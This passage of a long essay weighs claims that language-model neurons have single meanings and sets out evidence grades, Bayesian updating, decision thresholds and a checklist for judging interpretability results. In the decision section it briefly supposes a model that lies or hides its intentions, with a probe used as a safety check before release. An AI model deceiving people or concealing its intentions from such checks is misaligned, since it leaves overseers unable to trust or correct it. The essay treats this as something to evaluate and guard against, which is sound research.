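- **Sparsity.** When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.
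- **Few roles.** They grouped each neuron's activity into "modes" according to the components that drive the neuron and the ones that use its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect.
- **Prediction.** A model that read a neuron's description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, in a comparison with random text.

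This clearly improves on the essay, because the researchers traced causes and tested descriptions instead of only judging examples. The sparsity result also gives a reason to care less about weak activations, at least for average performance. But "most neurons" is a weaker claim than 90%, and Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One of their examples, a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, passes a test for one main job but doesn't have a single meaning.

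The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. The description "ships" would separate the Titanic neuron's strongest passages from random ones almost as well as "the Titanic" would. Most of the judge's flags could also be wrong if a neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and 4,995 of the others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

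A harder test used descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. The test covered only the range where activations are strong, so it doesn't measure how well the descriptions work outside that range.

An earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, meaning that researchers need no more neurons than autoencoder features to describe a computation. This supports Goodfire's choice to study neurons, but it doesn't establish how many meanings each neuron has.

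The outside check is inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an unreviewed forum post about 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. The share fell with size in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, but the number rose:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
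| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The post also points out that, in the model Goodfire tested, the experiment left untouched the one expert that processes every token. If that expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. None of this shows that the neurons have several meanings. It matters more for the forecast, because an explanation of a larger model's answer would have to cover more neurons.

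### Reception and interests

The most excited reactions came from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability. Dean Ball wrote that the day might be among the most important in the history of deep learning, and an employee who posts as roon said it was possibly "a major moment in scientific history". Ball was more careful in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He warns in *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about what follows from that.

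Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the essay in his newsletter, thezvi. He quotes an observer who found that half the people he followed were celebrating it, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, a co-author of the 2023 study, were calling it "fine". Mowshowitz considers the work important but partly overstated, and he notes that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

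Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made the most specific objections. According to IBTimes UK, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata can't answer this criticism by adding more examples judged by the same definition.

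Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could have one role when it fires alone and another when it fires with a second neuron. If 286,000 neurons matter for one token, as in the outside check, they form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs probably do nothing of interest, but describing each neuron separately doesn't show which pairs matter.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire publications, adds that such results depend on the texts the researchers use. People want interpretability largely to anticipate harmful behaviour in unusual situations, and ordinary text may contain few of those.

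Cammarata anticipated some of these objections. He calls the Qwen audits preliminary, treats any single cleanliness score as a rough guide, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without a number. He thinks whether a neuron has one meaning is almost the wrong question, and prefers to ask what it lets through and what it keeps out. The technical paper's focus on causal roles follows from that idea. That focus is a reasonable reply to the charge of looseness, but it changes the claim, because a neuron can have one effect on later layers while responding to several kinds of text.

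Goodfire has a commercial interest in the forecast, because customers and investors have more reason to pay if networks are easy to understand. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes its main product, Ember, as a platform that decodes the neurons inside a model, and lists Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026, Goodfire announced another $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion. But the company built its reputation on sparse autoencoders, which the essay treats as largely unnecessary, and Cammarata is retracting his own conclusions. Loyalty to old results is therefore an unlikely explanation for the essay's claims, although announcing a dramatic reversal also attracts attention.

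### A test that would decide the matter

The counting claims need confirmatory work, which two teams could do on public models:

1. Draw 400 poles at random from all layers of Qwen3-32B, and 500 new neurons from GPT-2 XL. With 400 poles, the sampling error around 90% is about 3 points.
2. Have the first team write a description of at most 20 words for each, using one collection of texts, and publish the descriptions before choosing the test texts. If a description needs "or" to join two unrelated things, it counts as two jobs.
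3. Collect new texts and divide each pole's activations into ten bands, from near zero to the maximum. Take ten passages from each band.
4. Ask raters who don't know the hypothesis to predict the activation in each passage from the description alone. Report the results for each band, and an overall score that weights the bands by how often they occur.
5. Repeat the predictions with shuffled descriptions, so that each pole gets the description of another one. Some of these should come from poles with a similar topic, because a random swap is too easy to detect.
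6. Ask other raters how many jobs each pole has, and mix in false poles made from the texts of two unrelated ones.
7. Have the second team, outside Goodfire, write its own descriptions and repeat the analysis without seeing the first team's results.

The false poles would measure f in the earlier formula. If raters found a single job for 90% of real poles and 60% of false ones, the 90% would mean very little. If the figure for false poles were 5% instead, Nanda's objection about looseness would be much weaker. The bands would show the activation strengths at which the descriptions no longer hold. A description that beats its shuffled control only in the top two bands supports a claim only about strong activations.

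In *Curve Detectors*, an earlier study of InceptionV1, Cammarata and his co-authors checked the full range by classifying images at different activation strengths. They concluded that any second function of the curve-detecting neurons would have to be rare. Tigges and colleagues have done part of what the new test requires, but they used their own descriptions, compared against random text and studied a different model. The researchers who did the outside check have announced a labelling study of the 90% claim.

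### Verdict on each claim

The V shape is a plausible account of why one neuron responds to both cats and cars, and the examples of foxes, flames and pool tables support it. Nobody has yet shown that the shape alone drives the neuron, and Cammarata's revision keeps cats and cars in the description. The retrained networks are promising evidence that architecture caused much of the mess in InceptionV1's late layers, but blind ratings are still needed. Together, the V-shape account and the retrained networks weaken the best-known examples of superposition, but they don't show that language models lack it.

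The 90% figure from the Qwen3-32B audit is a developer's preliminary estimate that counts poles and uses a loose rule. The technical paper, which studies another Qwen model, makes it more credible that most neurons have one dominant role when strongly active. Nobody has confirmed the percentages.

Modern tools can probably describe many more GPT-2 XL neurons than the 1.7% figure suggested. The 70% figure from the sample has a small sampling error but an unknown rating error, so we can't yet use it to measure how many neurons have single meanings. It also doesn't show a fortyfold improvement.

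*The forecast.* Cammarata calls the strongest version of his forecast, that studying neurons directly might be most of what the field needs, "highly speculative". Clean neurons would make the work easier, but explaining a behaviour also requires knowing how hundreds of thousands of them interact, including on unusual inputs. The evidence so far justifies more research on neurons but gives little basis for predicting how soon anyone will understand a whole language model.

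## Reaching and wording a verdict

Words like "plausible" and "promising", which described some of Cammarata's claims, mean different things to different readers. A verdict is easier to compare and dispute if the assessor also gives the claim a grade based on the kind of evidence behind it.

### A graded scale

| Grade | Minimum evidence | Strongest wording it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A testable claim that names the model, internal object, relation and scope, plus at least one relevant observation | "may", "suggests" |
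| Association | Activations predict the property on new data, and do so better than the input alone, a control task and an untrained network | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| Causal support | Changing the activations changes the behaviour more than matched control changes do, while unrelated abilities survive | "affects", "contributes to" |
| Robust causal support | The effect also holds for new inputs and a second method of intervention, and the researchers have tested the main rival explanation | "is necessary for" or "is sufficient for", whichever they tested |
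| Independently replicated within a stated scope | A separate team gets the causal result with its own code and data | The same wording, with a list of the models |

Each of the last two grades includes the requirements of the grade before it. A claim can reach "causal support" without first reaching "association", because a researcher can ablate an attention head without training a probe. A probing result that three teams have repeated stays at "association", with the replications noted, because repeating it doesn't show that the model uses the information. A grade covers only the models tested, so outside evidence that open-weight models detect injected concepts can't raise the grade of Lindsey's results on Claude.

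A causal grade requires a control that tests the rival explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examined whether models have causal access to what they describe when they explain themselves. It used three increasingly targeted kinds of evidence, from attribution scores to information recovered from the activations. Each looked positive at first but failed a control designed for the specific way it could mislead.

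Claims that contain "smallest" or "only" need far more evidence than the table suggests. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that a single example proves that some circuit of a given size is sufficient, but proving that it is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller circuit. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If four reproduce a behaviour, 497,784 sets of one, two or three heads might also do so. Researchers who haven't excluded those sets should write "a sufficient circuit".

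Two verdicts don't fit on the scale. A claim is *contradicted* if one of its predictions failed a fair test, and *underdetermined* if a rival explanation fits the evidence about equally well.

### The tiers of the Mechanistic Validity project

The website Mechanistic Validity has a more detailed scale for claims about circuits. Its taxonomy page is dated 16 May 2026. The site names no author or institution and appears to have no paper behind it, so the only grounds for accepting its tiers are the reasons given for them.

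Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* traces the idea of tiers partly to GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence that lists reasons for raising or lowering a rating. *Verdicts* rejects a single score such as 0.73 because it would suggest too much precision and hide which kind of evidence is missing.

| Their tier | Main requirements | Nearest grade above |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a testable prediction and one measurement | Proposed or association |
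| Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than ablating a random set of the same size | Causal support |
| Mechanistically supported | The circuit is also sufficient, affects this behaviour more than others, and gives consistent results | Robust causal support |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds for new prompts or another model size | Robust causal support, with more evidence |
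| Validated (within scope) | The researchers have explained every component and confirmed a new quantitative prediction | None |

The weakest kind of evidence limits a claim's tier, so an unreliable measurement keeps the claim at "proposed" however good its intervention results look. New evidence can also lower a tier. In a 2022 study, the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 recovered 87% of the behaviour when the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations. In 2024, Miller and others found that the figure fell below 50% when the replacement activations came from other texts instead. A verdict on a circuit should therefore name the ablation method.

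None of these tiers requires a second team, so a developer could reach the highest one on its own closed model without letting anyone else see the data. But the scale in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), designed for AI-assisted science in general, distinguishes between support from the original experiments and replication with independent data or in another laboratory. This distinction matters for unreviewed claims because a second team may not repeat the first team's mistakes.

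The Mechanistic Validity site also contradicts itself. *The Five Validity Types* ranks "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported" and says that no published paper has reached "validated". *Case Studies* nevertheless gives the "validated" verdict to a 2023 study of a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. *Case Studies* also rates a GPT-2 circuit that compares years as "causally suggestive", while *Verdict Tier 3* rates it as "mechanistically supported".

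One worked example in Mechanistic Validity's *How to Write a Verdict Statement* breaks the project's own rules. It gives the label "causally suggestive (pending baselines)" to a component that scored 0.48 on a test that swaps activations, although nobody had ablated the component or calculated what a random direction would score. On another page, the authors warn that 0.48 is unimpressive if a random direction gets 0.44.

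The requirements are still a useful checklist, but someone who writes that a circuit "is triangulated according to Mechanistic Validity" is citing an anonymous opinion.

### Updating a probability

A grade describes the evidence, but someone who has to act on a claim also needs to estimate how likely it is to be true. A surprising claim, for example, may remain unlikely even after one good experiment supports it.

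The estimate starts with a *prior*, the probability before the new evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim H is true than if it is false:

$$\frac{p(H\mid E)}{p(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{p(H)}{p(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{p(E\mid H)}{p(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Suppose an assessor starts with a prior of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, that a certain circuit drives a behaviour. A first study finds evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 4 to 3, or about 57%. A second study also reports success but reuses the first study's code and data, so the assessor gives it a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

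| Evidence so far | Latest ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| First study | 4 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Second study, with shared code and data | 1.5 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Second study, wrongly treated as independent | 4 | 16 to 3 | 84% |

The ratio of 4 could come from a benchmark with known answers. Suppose the method reports a circuit in 16 of 20 networks that contain it and in 4 of 20 that don't. The ratio is then 0.8/0.2, or 4.

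The weight of the second study's success depends on how likely it was *given that the first had succeeded*. If the claim is true, that probability might be 0.9. If the claim is false, the first success came from either luck or a flaw in the code or data, and the assessor might think these equally likely. A flaw would produce a second success with a probability of 0.9, and luck would do so with a probability of 0.3, for an average of 0.6. The second success therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

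These numbers are rough. With 4 false reports in 20 networks, the actual rate of false reports could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. That uncertainty alone would put the probability after the first study between 38% and 82%. Planted circuits may also be easier to find than natural ones. The prior is often little more than a judgement about how similar claims have fared, so it helps to try several. A prior of 10% would give 31% after the first study, and a prior of 50% would give 80%.

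Unreported attempts lower the ratio too. If a team runs five independent analyses and publishes only the best one, the chance of at least one success is 67% when the claim is false and almost 100% when it is true. The published success has a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 4.

Ten posts that retell one experiment count as one piece of evidence, because people would retell it whether or not it was right. The pages that retold Vogel's seahorse analysis are an example. Each retelling has a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who started at 25% and gave all ten posts a ratio of 4 would end up above 99.999% based on one experiment.

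Even separate experiments may have more in common than their authors realise. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018) studied about 51,000 published claims on how drugs affect genes. About 90% had low support, usually from a single paper. The finding in its title suggests that agreement within a close-knit community should count for less. Interpretability may have a similar problem, because many researchers use the same few models and software libraries.

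Likelihood ratios also don't cover everything people want from an explanation. In *Evaluating explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the Bayesian approach as one of four philosophical perspectives on what makes an explanation good. A long list of exceptions might predict the data well but explain poorly how a network works.

### How much evidence a decision needs

Let a be the cost of acting on a claim that is false, and b the cost of ignoring one that is true. Acting is worthwhile if the probability p satisfies

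$$p>\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If a researcher would lose one week by following a false lead and miss a gain worth five weeks by ignoring a true one, a lead is worth pursuing when its probability of being true is above 1/6, or about 17%. The circuit claim's probability was 25% before anyone had run the first study, so it was already worth pursuing.

Suppose a company wants to release a model because a probe supposedly detects its lies. If the probe doesn't work, releasing the model causes 100 units of harm. If the probe works and the company waits anyway, the delay causes 5. The company should release the model only if the probability that the probe works is above about 95%. With the same numbers, a warning that the model hides its intentions justifies a delay even if the probability that it is true is only about 5%. The evidence needed for a safety decision therefore depends on whether someone uses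 the claim to remove a safeguard or to add one.

| Use of the claim | Cost if it is false | Grade to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to study next | Some wasted weeks | Proposed |
| Investigating a safety warning | A delay | Proposed |
| Stating in public that a component causes a behaviour | People repeat the mistake and may never see a correction | Causal support, preferably robust |
| Removing a safeguard | The harm it would have prevented | Independently replicated, and tested on the model in use |
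| Filing a statement with a regulator | Regulators and users may rely on it for years | Independently replicated, with code and settings archived |

A public statement can include weaker evidence if the wording matches the strength of that evidence, for example by calling a probing result a prediction. A regulatory filing allows less freedom. In the pre-registered circuit study, equally defensible settings led to contradictory statements about the same small model. A result about a closed model can receive the top grade only if the developer gives an outside team access to the parameters. Otherwise, the filing should call the result self-reported.

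Lan and colleagues outline how auditors could check a claim about a medical model. In their example, the model reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible. The auditors first specify the exact model version, code and test set. They then read some of the texts and confirm that the altered versions change the clinical meaning but remain fluent. They repeat the patching and compare the results with baselines only after these steps.

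Even the top grade on the scale applies only to claims about the model, but some users want to learn about something else. For example, if a model trained on biological data appears to use a certain mechanism, a biologist might take this as evidence that cells use it too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that such findings should supply hypotheses for scientists in the other field to test on their own data.

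### Wording the verdict

Readers need to know whether a claim failed a test or was never tested. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses the labels "support", "refute" and "uncertain", and puts claims with no real evidence under "refute", on the grounds that the burden of proof lies with the claim. This is reasonable for deciding whether to accept a claim today, but if a published verdict did the same, readers couldn't tell whether the next step is to run the first experiment or to give up on the claim.

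The following sentences use cases from earlier sections. Each names the model, the method and the scope:

| Verdict | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Supported | *In Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, injecting a concept at some layers makes the model report an injected thought, which it never did in 30 and 50 trials, respectively, without an injection.* |
| Partly supported | *In Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping J-lens directions changes some of the model's reports, but swapping the middle step of two-step questions has only a weak effect, which may not involve that step.* |
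| Untested | *Selected images suggest that neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to V shapes, but nobody has published a test with plain V-shaped drawings.* |
| Contradicted | *In Llama 3.1 8B, "yes" answers about injected thoughts do not show detection, because injection shifted factual control questions almost equally across 40 combinations of layer and strength.* |

The last sentence contradicts one inference from one kind of question. That is a much narrower claim than saying Llama 3.1 8B has no access to its internal states.

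The template in *Verdicts* also includes the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence and the main gap. The gap is the most useful part, and it should name a specific missing test, such as one with cats seen from behind, because "needs more research" doesn't tell anyone what to do. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Audit a Claim* advises checking every sentence of the results and discussion for wording stronger than the evidence. Assessors should check their own verdicts in the same way.

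### Proposed reforms

The call by Lan and colleagues, published in the Association for Computational Linguistics' July 2026 conference proceedings, starts from the two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other. Both papers studied small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as different ways of shuffling a few objects. In 2023, Chughtai and others explained the computation using matrices representing the elements. In 2024, Stander and others explained it using cosets, equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. Wu and others reconciled the two accounts in a third paper. Until then, someone who had read only one of the first two had little reason to doubt it.

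Lan and colleagues propose *continuous collaborative reviewing*, in which researchers keep adding to the record of a claim after publication. On a shared platform, they would post failed attempts, small corrections and partial results, together with the code. Lan and colleagues give the example of a forum comment in which a researcher retested the Mary and John circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. On the platform, such a result would appear beside the claim instead of in an old discussion thread. (They call an exact repeat a "replication" and a varied one a "reproduction", the reverse of the usage here.)

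They also want software to record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. The software would alert people following a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false. The record would also show when ten posts depend on one experiment. The platform might have drawn attention to the disagreement about groups sooner, but someone would still have had to do the work in the third paper.

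Pre-registration stops researchers from picking the best-scoring of 160 probes afterwards, because they publish their prediction, analysis and passing score before they collect the test data. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* includes it in the first stage of a three-stage procedure. The researcher registers a prediction and tests it blind on models not used to develop it, then intervenes at several strengths with controls, and finally tests the claim on unfamiliar data. Pre-registration doesn't correct a badly chosen measure, because a team can register a flawed test and pass it honestly.

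A third reform is to release experiments that others can run, which would expose settings that a paper's text leaves out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) released notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. One of the survey's figures also colours citations by whether the work has been formally published, a practice other authors could easily copy. The survey also proposes a common framework for evaluating claims, but it shares three authors with the call for continuous reviewing, so the two papers are not independent endorsements of common standards. Tools such as MechEvalAgent could rerun released code with little effort. Disclosing identification assumptions, as Lin and Liu want, would help with problems that rerunning code cannot detect.

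### Objections to common standards

Checking takes time and brings researchers little prestige. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews would give them a reason to do it, but the platform doesn't yet have users, and no one has tested whether people would contribute. Lan and colleagues also concede that exhaustive tests would cost too much on the largest models. Matching the grade to the decision reduces the work, since most forum posts are only leads and need few checks until someone wants to rely on them.

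Another objection is that the field changes too fast for written rules. Lan and colleagues answer that researchers could revise shared guidelines at any time instead of waiting for an official new edition. But if the guidelines change often, "meets the guidelines" means little without the date and version.

Lan and colleagues argue that even if researchers judge a method only by whether it works, someone still has to define "works" and check that the benchmark resembles real use. For steering, the evaluation would include cases where the model gets worse at something else.

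The most serious worry is about fixing standards too early. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited known circuits to make pairs of equal size, then used a standard faithfulness test to compare the circuits in each pair. The test sometimes gave a higher score to the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. The test replaces the signals outside a circuit, which changes the conditions in which the remaining components work. The same misranking occurred when software searched for circuits. If a guideline had required a high score on this test, researchers would have had a reason to publish the worse circuit.

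Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be minimal and open to challenge, and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Geng and colleagues' result supports this warning. For now, it seems sensible to require researchers to report their settings, controls and failures, but not to require any particular score.

### Checklist

1. **Save the source.** Keep a dated copy, note the version, and check whether a reviewed version exists.
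2. **Rewrite the claim.** Name the model, internal object, relation and scope, and say what result would count against it.
3. **Identify the level.** Decide whether the claim needs an association, an intervention or a counterfactual test.
4. **For an anecdote,** get the exact prompt, model version, settings, number of attempts and a control prompt. Treat a model's self-description as evidence only if someone knows the right answer independently.
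5. **For a probe,** compare it with the most common class, the input alone, a control task and an untrained network. Then look for results on data from another source.
6. **For an intervention,** look for controls of the same size, results at several strengths, a second method and a test of unrelated abilities.
7. **For a feature or circuit,** ask whether it recurs with another seed, metric and size, and who checked its label.
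8. **Test the best rival explanation.** If nobody has done so, name the experiment that would separate the two.
9. **Check who could repeat the work.** For a closed model, separate what outsiders have confirmed from what only the developer has reported.
10. **Count independent evidence.** Group studies that share code, data or authors, and count retellings once. Include failures.
11. **Assign the grade** whose requirements the evidence fully meets, or mark the claim as contradicted or underdetermined.
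12. **Estimate the probability** if a decision depends on it, using several priors and ratios.
13. **Compare it with the use.** Ask what a mistake would cost in each direction.
14. **Write the verdict** with the model, method, scope, date and the next experiment that could change it.
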